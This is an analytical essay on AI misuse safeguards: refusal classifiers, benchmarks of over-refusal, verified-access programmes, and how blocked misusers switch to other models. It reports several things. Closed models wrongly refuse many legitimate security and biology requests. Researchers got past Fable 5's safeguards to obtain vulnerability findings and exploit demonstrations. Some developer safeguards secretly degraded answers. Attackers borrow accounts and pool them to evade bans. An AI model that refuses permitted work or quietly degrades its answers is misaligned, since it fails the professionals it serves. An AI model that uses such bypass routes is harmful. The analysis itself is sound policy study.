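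Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls these the "safety margin". A request near the boundary has to look clearly safe to get an answer, so the classifier misses fewer harmful ones. Someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards is also likely to reach only the harmless requests inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the false positives to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could release the model's other abilities widely.

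#### The Amazon report

Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. After learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users until 1 July.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had got no further than the safety margin and had obtained only routine defensive work.

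The company badly wanted the controls lifted, so its own tests need outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had found the vulnerabilities by asking questions that normal defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion.

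Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers only one technique and doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against others. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

By Anthropic's account, the extra block had little direct benefit. It sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, which had just found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so a misuser could get the same help without leaving the product. In the net-value formula, displacement was close to 1 for this work, and the additional false positives fell on programmers. The best argument for the block is that a wider buffer makes more dangerous abilities harder to reach. The block may also have helped to bring the model back for everyone else.

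The dispute showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting a scale with four criteria: how much more the bypass lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work remains to turn it into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same tasks.

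Anthropic later reversed part of the restriction. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the successor model was allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, the main thing the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and for writing exploits still went to weaker models. Anthropic expected users of its programming tool to see about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards.

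#### Biology, blocked almost entirely at first

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. A weaker model answered them instead, whether the user was a virologist or someone who wanted a blood test explained. Anthropic's reason was that building a narrower classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a change the company made on 7 August. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the request, fell by about 85 per cent. Patients, students and doctors gained most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet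 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The remaining cases are hard because the same work can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Even a classifier that accurately distinguishes questions about symptoms from questions about viral engineering can't distinguish between people who ask the same viral engineering question with different plans.

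#### Downgrades that users couldn't see

Another set of Fable 5's safeguards secretly targeted people who used it to develop advanced AI models. The model stayed the same, but Anthropic could make its answers less useful, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal processing. Anthropic estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

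Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that enforcing the rule through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms." This is an argument about adverse selection, because a contract term alone would have held back only the rivals who keep their promises and given the others an advantage.

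AI researchers objected, and Anthropic gave way the day after the release, though it kept the restriction itself. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, with a reason given to API customers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

Secrecy makes evasion harder, because a rival who doesn't know he has been caught has no reason to try another wording. But it harms an honest researcher caught by mistake more than an open refusal would. She may take the poor answer for the model's best, build on it, and never think of appealing. The developer loses too, since users can't complain about false positives they don't notice.

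### How often the blocks stop security professionals

Independent tests suggest that professionals are wrongly refused far more often than company-wide averages imply. The most detailed test for cybersecurity is *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Columbia University, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the company depthfirst. It gave ten models 430 pieces of software with known vulnerabilities and set three tasks for each: find and explain the flaw, write a minimal demonstration that it is real, and write a working exploit.

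Three security experts rated each demonstration from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring someone to an attack. A level 1 demonstration might only crash a program, while a level 4 demonstration is practically an attack. Saebo and colleagues counted explanations and demonstrations at levels 1 and 2 as safe, and everything else as risky. The ratings seem to measure danger, since one model produced exploits in 26 out of 27 cases when given a working level 4 demonstration, compared with 15 when it started from nothing.

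Five of the seven closed-weight models refused all 703 risky requests, but they also refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the 587 safe ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate of the ten models, and it behaved almost exactly as if it had been told to explain flaws and refuse everything else. It rejected all 157 low-risk demonstrations along with the dangerous ones. The older Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93 per cent of the low-risk demonstrations but only 76 per cent of the high-risk ones. The three open-weight models refused almost nothing and succeeded at about 60 per cent of the risky tasks that the researchers could check.

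Among the closed models, 99.5 per cent of refusals came from the provider's filters or from a fallback to a weaker model, rather than from the models themselves.

These percentages overstate how much refusals disrupt an ordinary working day, because the researchers chose tasks close to the boundary between safe and risky, and counted each fallback as a refusal even though a real user would have got some answer. That boundary is also uncertain. When Saebo and colleagues compared pairs of expert ratings, about one pair in six disagreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky, and no classifier can satisfy both experts in those cases. Still, refusals can come when help is urgent. After OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's defenders found that leading models refused to help with critical parts of the response, and they switched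 to open-weight models.

### Biologists and the wording of a request

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether biology safeguards respond to danger or to vocabulary in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. They gave models 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that hid a hazard in the attached data. One routine task asked for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, a step towards an antivenom. A hazardous one asked for help producing the protein in an attached file, without saying it was a toxin.

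Across 16 combinations of model and software, the models refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work. The two refusal rates were closely correlated (0.91), so combinations that caught more hazards mostly did so by refusing more of everything. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen", which appeared in the published research but not in the hidden hazards.

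The researchers designed the hazardous tasks to get past simple screening, so the results don't show that filters miss openly dangerous requests. But a careful attacker would also avoid alarming words, which an honest biologist has no reason to avoid. Several of the researchers work for LatchBio, which provided the platform for the tests and has a commercial interest in AI tools that biologists can use.

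Some models separate the two groups much better. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences, some of which encoded toxins.

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Switching from Sonnet 5 to Opus 4.8 would lower the refusal rate by 6.4 percentage points for toxins and 31 points for harmless sequences. If the two kinds were equally common, the switch would seem worthwhile unless a missed toxin did more than about five times as much damage as a wrongful refusal. A real toxin may do vastly more damage than that, but toxins are also vastly rarer in real traffic, so the comparison, as with any other threshold, has to weigh the damage from each error against how common each kind of sequence is.

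### Why saying who you are doesn't help

A professional who meets a refusal will naturally explain herself, but an explanation can make refusal more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams made while defending live computer systems in a US college competition. The models dated from 2024, so the refusal rates of 12.2 per cent overall and 43.8 per cent for requests to make a system more secure are out of date, but the effect of an explanation is still worth remembering. The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned the competition or the user's defensive role, compared with 11.6 per cent of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent.

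Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such statements with people trying to trick them. Newer models react less consistently. Saebo and colleagues added a sentence of context to 50 of their tasks and found little change in three of the five models they tested. When the user claimed to be working on a lab assignment, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 37 per cent of the safe requests, down from 53 per cent, and still refused all the risky ones. With the same sentence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused 21 per cent of the risky requests, down from 55 per cent, while its help with safe ones stayed the same.

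Neither reaction helps the honest user. But people can fake a typed explanation as easily as they can misreport their income, so a developer has good reason to ignore explanations it can't check.

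## Verified access for users with a legitimate need

Economists who worked on Akerlof's problem in the 1970s looked for a kind of proof that is practical for honest people to provide but not for others. Verified access applies their answer to AI models.

### Signalling and screening

Michael Spence set out one version in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, employers can't distinguish productive workers, who are worth 2 to them, from less productive ones, who are worth 1. Education teaches nothing useful, but each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a productive worker ½. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units and 1 to everyone else. Getting y units therefore raises a worker's pay by 1, so if y is between 1 and 2, only productive workers get the education.

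Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly. A requirement of 1.9 sorts them no better than 1.1, but it costs each productive worker 0.95 instead of 0.55. A developer should likewise ask for the least proof that keeps misusers out.

Spence's workers signal by choosing to prove their type, which they already know. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz studied screening, where the side that lacks the information designs a choice that reveals it, in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976). An insurer can offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one. Customers who expect accidents choose full cover, and safer customers choose partial cover. This shows the insurer who is safer, but it leaves those customers with less insurance than they would have bought at a fair price.

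A developer can set terms of access that deter criminals more than legitimate users. For example, if it keeps members' conversations for review, an authorised tester loses some privacy, but a criminal creates evidence against himself.

### When proof separates the groups

Let a be what access is worth to a user, and e what it costs him in money, time and risk to pass the check. The check separates the groups if

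**e < a for legitimate users, and e > a for misusers**

Suppose a penetration tester loses 50 hours a year to wrongful refusals. At $80 an hour, access is worth $4,000 to her. A criminal expects to make $3,000 from the same access. These figures and the costs below are invented.

| Check | Cost to the tester | Cost to the criminal | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed statement of purpose | $1 | $1 | Both |
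| Photo ID and selfie | $30 | $300, for someone else's identity | Both |
| ID, professional accreditation and client references | $600 | $15,000, for a convincing front company | Only the tester |
| The same, when a member will rent out an account | $600 | $500, for the rental | Both |

The third check works until someone offers the criminal a cheaper way in. His e is the lowest of his costs to forge, steal or rent, so once renting is the cheapest option, stricter paperwork does not raise e.

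The rent a member would accept for lending her access to a criminal depends on what she risks. If she has a 5 per cent chance of being caught and would lose only her $4,000 access, lending costs her $200 on average, so a rent of $500 is profitable. If the chance is 20 per cent and she would also lose a $50,000 job, lending costs her $10,800 on average, far more than the criminal would pay. Contract terms and bans can therefore deter members from lending their access, even though they do little to deter a judgment-proof criminal.

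No verification cost would deter a state-backed group that values access at $1 million and still keep honest testers. The group would pay $15,000 for a front company, and a check that cost it $1 million would probably drive out every honest tester first. For the most dangerous abilities, a developer may have to choose members by hand or keep the block for everyone.

### Access for security work

Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October 2026.

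| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Main evidence | Photo ID, plus business registration for organisations | Also proof of professional testing work, and background checks | Also authority to test such systems |
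| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with the US government. All tiers still prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check without relying on the applicant, such as an entry in a public registry, which resembles the employers' reports in the Danish tax experiment. It says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A small testing firm without accreditation can still qualify for Red Team Access. It needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or redacted piece of work.

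A member firm needs separate approval to use Claude on a customer's systems, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Without that limit, one approved firm could pass its access on to thousands of people nobody had checked.

In April 2026, only about 40 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By October, all three tiers included newer Mythos models, so an individual bug hunter who passed the checks could use one. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* reported that OpenAI had planned since April to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

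OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak. Individuals can apply only for the Blue tier. It reduces refusals in work such as malware analysis on some models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. The Red tier, for approved organisations, reduces them on Astra too and adds a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. Members must also switch on the relaxed safeguards, which limits the damage if someone approves an entire company when only its security team needs access.

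Neither company's programme pages give the number of applicants, approvals or rejections, so outsiders can't work out how often they reject legitimate users. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports an approval by Anthropic within three hours and says public work tied to a known organisation was probably the reason. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, says that Anthropic approved a researcher instantly but OpenAI rejected him even though he had passed the identity check. Two anecdotes can't show which company has the better check, but if the forum account is accurate, at least one company misjudged this researcher.

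### Access for biology

Biologists have fewer routes to verified access. Anthropic names a Life Sciences Verification Program in its November usage policy. In August, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. By then it had enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, that gives life scientists access to Mythos models.

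OpenAI has a separate family of models for life scientists, GPT-Rosalind. At launch it was available only to qualified business customers in the United States, according to eWeek's *GPT-Rosalind*. Labs at US universities can now apply too, through the head of the lab. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier, which is for everyday work and has stricter monitoring, and a Research tier, which is for frontier work and includes the newest model. One lab's approval doesn't cover other labs at the same university, even if their members have a university email address.

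OpenAI's *Request access* sets criteria for the institution as much as for the scientist. An applicant must do research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse by insiders, and name someone accountable for safety. Organisations that want OpenAI's ordinary models to block fewer of their biology requests must also sign the terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. These require them to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and to cover third-party claims if someone uses their access in breach of the terms. As Shavell's model predicts, that promise to pay is worth little from a start-up with no assets.

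### Tying each subject to a credential

These programmes mostly unlock a whole field at a time. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes instead that experts divide a field into categories and decide what proof users must provide for each one. In its example from pathogen biology, anyone can ask about basic facts, questions about CRISPR gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

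When the model starts to answer, the system classifies the answer and checks whether the user holds the right credential. If she doesn't, the system refuses and tells her which one she needs. If the classification is uncertain, the system can let the answer through with extra logging or review. These checks would also hinder an attacker who splits a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts, because some of the parts would need a credential too.

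Wybitul distinguishes two uses of the scheme. A developer could require credentials only for requests it currently refuses, which leaves no legitimate user worse off. Or it could require them for requests it currently answers, which closes gaps but inconveniences people who had no trouble before.

He estimated that inconvenience from a dataset of one million Claude conversations grouped by topic. Topics matching keywords such as "virus", "protein" and "infect" made up 0.85 per cent, which he takes as an upper limit on the share of queries that would trigger a check. The figure is low because few people are biologists. For a virologist the share might be close to 100 per cent, but she would only have to verify once, whereas refusals would slow her down on every request. The data came only from Claude's free and Pro plans, so they leave out laboratories that use the model through business accounts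 or their own software.

This estimate is the only measurement in the proposal. Wybitul ran no experiments, so he did not test whether credentials can be forged or whether a classifier can sort real answers into his categories. He also sketches a model that keeps its virology knowledge in a separate module. The system would check the user's credentials whenever that module switched on, and an attacker who kept it off to avoid the check would lose access to the knowledge. He calls this method entirely theoretical.

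Wybitul argues that the first use doesn't have to reduce safety, because developers can require proof strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries. This assumes the separation condition holds. If verified accounts are cheap to rent, adversaries can rent one and get the same access as its owner, and refusing everyone would have been safer.

### How verification fails

#### Stolen and borrowed identities

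Developers make impersonation harder by rejecting copies of documents and asking for a live selfie. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* also lets each person verify only one account or organisation. These checks don't stop a real member from handing over her account afterwards. OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak members to have a physical security key whose login credential can't be copied to another device, so a borrower needs more than a password. A member determined to share her access could still stay logged in and submit someone else's requests.

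Stolen API keys are an easier route, as the suspected ShinyHunters attackers showed. Anthropic requires members of its two higher tiers to turn off API keys, and will require the same of the lowest tier from 15 December 2026.

A borrowed account may show up as a sudden change in language, working hours or subject, or as more requests than one person could read. In 2025 Anthropic was paying outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials. Prices on such markets also indicate how strong a barrier the check is. If a verified account sells for $200, the check adds at most $200 to a buyer's costs, however demanding the application form is.

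#### Members who misuse real credentials

Insiders are harder to stop because their proof is genuine. A virologist who wants to do harm faces the same e as her colleagues, so no document can distinguish her from them. In the September cases that Tom's Guide reported, some requests reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The researchers had also disguised the purpose of their work, and several of them might well have passed a check of their scientific credentials.

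The remedy, as with any moral hazard, is monitoring after approval. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) borrows this argument from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to identify customers and then watch their transactions. Both steps are needed because identity checks miss gradual misuse and monitoring alone can't connect suspicious behaviour to a person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) also treats access for vetted users as one layer of defence alongside monitoring, and suggests restricting users who often trigger the monitors.

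When an application describes the intended work, those monitors can compare it with what the users do. If a hospital's security team starts probing a bank, its activity no longer matches the approved work, even if each request looks professional. Anthropic lets organisations in the two higher tiers add only people from the team named in the application, which makes such mismatches easier to notice.

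#### Fraud through education and research programmes

Discount programmes, like the student scheme that fraudsters had already exploited, attract resellers and distillers who want cheap bulk use. In August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 subscriptions, free or at $15 a month. The head of a laboratory verifies and then adds the other members, so Anthropic relies on one person to vouch for the whole group. A four-person lab with 60 active accounts, or one whose members send the same prompts around the clock, would be worth investigating.

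A fraudster in this scheme gains computing time but not help with dangerous biology, because Claude Fable kept blocking professional biology requests from everyone. Keeping discounts separate from relaxed safeguards limits what a false application is worth. This lowers a instead of raising e, so honest scientists don't face a stricter check.

### Legitimate users who can't prove it

For some honest people, e is too high or no accepted proof exists. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* excludes student cards, digital IDs and temporary paper documents. A freelance penetration tester can show a passport but can't get Red Team Access, because Anthropic reserves it for organisations. A biologist at a university in Nairobi can't use OpenAI's academic route, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Wybitul suggested manual approval for researchers whose countries don't issue the usual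 certificates.

Anthropic may also turn down organisations that it can identify. In an October version of its programme page, Anthropic lists the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to provide access, and promises more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but an honest applicant can do little to disprove them.

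Verification can go wrong. In August, OpenAI removed some individual Daybreak members' access because of a mistake in its verification process and asked them to apply again. At the time, it allowed no retries or appeals. One member wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that the new check found him ineligible after he had used the programme for over a month. OpenAI now offers some applicants another attempt, but its support staff still can't overrule a decision.

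In October 2026, some holders of Russian passports said they had lost their ordinary Claude accounts after an identity check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) relays complaints collected by Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet. A paying subscriber living in New Zealand on a four-year visa reported being suspended immediately after submitting the passport. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences.

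Anthropic had not explained these cases. Its published reasons for a ban don't include Russian citizenship, but they do include opening an account from an unsupported location, which some users may have done before emigrating. People who passed the checks without trouble also had little reason to post about it. The reports therefore don't show that nationality caused the suspensions.

Even an unconfirmed risk can discourage honest users. If someone believes a check has a 10 per cent chance of costing him an account worth $2,000, his e rises by $200. He may decide to accept the refusals instead, while a criminal using a stolen identity risks only that identity. A check meant to prevent adverse selection then causes it, because it deters honest users more than criminals.

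### The privacy objection

Verification links a person's legal name to a record of what they asked. Wybitul acknowledges the risks of surveillance and leaks. A researcher who studies spyware used by her own government has good reason to fear both. Retaining the data needed for monitoring also leaves more for a thief to steal or a court to obtain.

Anthropic replies that it collects only what it needs to confirm identity. An outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can look at them, for instance to decide an appeal, but doesn't train models on them or copy them to its own systems, so there are fewer places from which they could leak. Anthropic says it will still answer valid legal demands, and Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention.

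Verified access is voluntary, and anyone who declines it keeps the ordinary model. This is a good defence of the scheme for users who are rarely blocked, but a weaker one for professionals whose daily work the ordinary model refuses. It also doesn't cover the checks that Anthropic runs on some ordinary accounts. Wybitul recommends logging tools that summarise use without exposing individual conversations. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the retained data in cloud storage they control. Independent researchers, who have no such storage and no legal department, will still have to trust the developer.

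## Where blocked users go instead

If a developer refuses a user, bans them or denies them verified access, they can try another developer, a reseller or an open-weight model. The harm a block prevents is therefore the harm they would have done with the blocked model minus the harm they do with their next best tool.

### Counting harm instead of attempts

The net-value formula measures displacement, d, as a share of stopped attempts. That works if the substitute is as good as the original. If it is worse, d should be weighted by harm:

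**d = q·h′/h**

Here q is the share of stopped users who carry on with another tool, h is the average harm they would have done with the blocked model, and h′ is the average harm they do with the substitute.

Suppose a block stops ten intruders who would each have done $100,000 of damage, but six of them switch to a weaker model and do $40,000 each. Although 60 per cent of the intruders moved, d measured by harm is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 per cent, so the block has prevented $760,000 of the $1 million in damage.

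Delay lowers h′ because it gives victims time to repair their systems. A lower-quality model also lowers h′, especially when users can't correct its mistakes themselves. Changing suppliers can also expose the user. The underground service Xanthorox advertised itself as a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware, but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Its customers' requests were therefore going to companies that look for criminals.

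A developer can roughly estimate h′ by giving the blocked tasks to rival and open-weight models, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. Estimating q is harder because it depends on motive as well as ability. Few of the vDOS booter's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, but professional criminals would presumably have tried harder.

### Evidence that misusers switch

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operators had gone ahead without ChatGPT, using hashtags and memes, some of them apparently made with other AI tools.

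Hardly anyone saw the results. By late November, none of the YouTube videos OpenAI traced to the campaign had more than four views. The campaign would probably have failed even if ChatGPT had not refused to help, because OpenAI found across its cases that reach depended more on the popularity of the accounts posting the material than on the use of AI.

Bans have had similar results. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called Stop News in October 2024, but the operators later returned to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). They generated far fewer images with it than before and used it to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video tools. OpenAI also linked an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

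Some groups set up alternatives before they are banned. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group that used relay software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. If one company closes an account, the group can send the work to the others. For users like these, q is probably close to 1.

Some users also appear to be moving to open-weight models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that malware used by APT28, a hacking group with links to Russia, queried models hosted on Hugging Face for commands to collect a victim's files. The user behind the Takaichi campaign claimed that police teams had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

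Other evidence suggests that misusers still prefer the closed models. Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026) reports that attackers steal access to paid AI services, which would make little sense if a free model served them equally well. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators in China who reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks and used it to write posts against American data centres. They could have used a Chinese model, and OpenAI doesn't know why they didn't.

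#### What one company can't see

Each AI company sees only its own users. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals planning a mass attack had a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The exploit let them bypass the tool's two-factor authentication. Google was highly confident, based on the style of the code, that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw, but it didn't think the model was Gemini. The model's developer may not know it was used.

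A company also can't tell whether a blocked user gave up or switched to another model. OpenAI learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead only because the user came back with the status report. If the user had polished that report with Qwen, the refusal would have appeared to stop the campaign. The threat reports therefore prove that some misusers switch, but nobody can calculate q from them.

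### How far behind the open-weight models are

A block can keep an ability from a determined user only until the best open-weight model has it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and frontier models (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The research group Epoch AI lists its own estimates of the gap (*Open-weight models*).

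| Estimate | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |

The two organisations use different tests, so the table doesn't show that the hacking gap widened again in late 2026.

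The lag also depends on the task. On short hacking problems, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

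Safeguards hardly slowed the testers down. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a request, but complied after they repeated it a few times. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

#### What six months are worth

Suppose a new hacking ability would cause $2 million of harm a month if everyone had it, and a developer blocks it for the six months until an open-weight model catches up. If defenders use that time to fix the worst weaknesses, the ability may cause only $500,000 of harm a month afterwards. Over a year, the harm is $3 million with the block and $15 million without it, assuming defenders need the same six months either way. Displacement is therefore 20 per cent, even though every misuser has the ability by the end. If defenders do nothing, the harm is $12 million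 with the block and $24 million without it, so displacement is 50 per cent.

A block on a leading model is therefore most useful when someone makes use of the delay it causes. It also needs an expiry date, or at least a regular review, because it will keep wrongly blocking legitimate users after the benefit has gone.

### One strict provider and one lax one

Suppose two providers, A and B, offer equally good models. Each has 990 authorised testers and 10 criminals who use its model to write exploits. A introduces a strict block. Two of its criminals give up and eight move to B, along with 300 testers who are tired of false positives.

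| | Testers at A | Criminals at A | Testers at B | Criminals at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the block | 990 | 10 | 990 | 10 |
| After the block | 690 | 0 | 1,290 | 18 |

Misuse has fallen by 100 per cent in A's records, but by 10 per cent across both providers, from 20 criminals to 18. The 690 testers who stayed with A have a less useful product, and the 300 who left went to the trouble of moving, as Hugging Face's defenders did in July 2026.

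B has little reason to become stricter, because it has gained 300 honest customers and its new criminal customers mostly harm other people. If it did monitor its users, its flags would be right slightly more often than before, since criminals now make up 1.4 per cent of this group instead of 1 per cent, but the criminals chose B because it does little monitoring.

The result changes if A's model is much more capable than B's. If the criminals who switch to B can do only a quarter as much damage there, d falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

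### Whether to act alone

Suppose A's false positives cost its users $100,000 a year. When d is 0.8, blocking ten criminals is worth that cost only if each would have done more than $50,000 of harm. When d is 0.2, the threshold is $12,500. A developer with a clear lead can therefore justify a block that would be wasteful for a developer in the middle of the field. A block can also be justified when the possible harm is enormous, as with biological weapons.

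Anthropic applied some of this reasoning when it explained Claude Fable 5's hacking safeguards after the model's return in July 2026. It aimed to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. If many models could find a flaw, Anthropic thought it better to let Fable find it too, so that somebody would fix it. The safeguards still blocked many requests to find such flaws, as a safety margin.

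Anthropic also blocked ransomware and other malware outright, regardless of what other models could do. Many of the blocked users may turn to those models, but the block does little harm to honest users because few defenders need new ransomware. Penetration testing is a harder case because it is part of security professionals' daily work. Anthropic acknowledged this but blocked it until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

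The case against acting alone is strongest for ordinary hacking. An article in Lawfare describes an attacker who gave Claude vague, unskilled instructions and let it work out the rest. It argues that he could now get the same automation by running Qwen 3.6 on his own computer, with guardrails that are easy to remove. More advanced attacks are also becoming possible with open-weight models. Anthropic blocked exploit writing partly because attackers can build exploits from published security fixes. By the end of October, Epoch AI had used the open-weight GLM 5.3 to do this for six Firefox releases, before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. A closed model might be faster or more reliable, but an attacker with $1,000 can now build such an exploit without one.

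Driving misusers away also deprives developers of information about them. The user behind the Takaichi campaign kept bringing status reports to ChatGPT, and OpenAI learned from them about more than 100 tactics for harassing and silencing critics. A private copy of an open-weight model sends its developer no such records. When an answer would add little to what free tools can do, a developer may prevent more harm by answering and monitoring the user than by refusing. This would be reckless if a single answer could do serious damage.

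### Warning other companies

Companies can reduce displacement by telling each other whom they have caught. After banning several groups of hackers in 2025, OpenAI shared indicators with industry partners, which are technical traces that can help another company recognise the same operation. Google suggests that developers look for the network infrastructure of services that pool accounts. If several companies recognise the same service, the group behind it has to replace its accounts at all of them at once, which makes it harder to return. These measures don't affect someone who has already downloaded a model.

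A shared list of banned people could lock innocent users out of every major service. OpenAI says a meaningful share of threat activity consists of requests such as translating a text or building a website, which look innocent or suspicious depending on the context. If an investigator misreads the context and bans an honest user, the other companies would copy the mistake.

Suppose five companies each wrongly ban 0.05 per cent of honest users, independently of one another. An honest person who uses all five has almost no chance of losing every account. If each company automatically copies the others' bans, the chance rises to about 0.25 per cent, or 2,500 people in a million. A professional criminal would get around the bans by buying a new identity, but these honest users would have to appeal to the company that made the original mistake, and they may not know which one it was.

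Companies can avoid most of this by sharing leads instead of verdicts. A relay address or a distinctive piece of malware gives another company a reason to investigate, and that company can then decide whether to block the user based on what they did on its own service. Leads should also expire, because an address that belonged to a criminal last year may belong to a student now. An automatic ban across companies would need much stronger evidence and a single place to appeal.

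### Minimum standards in law

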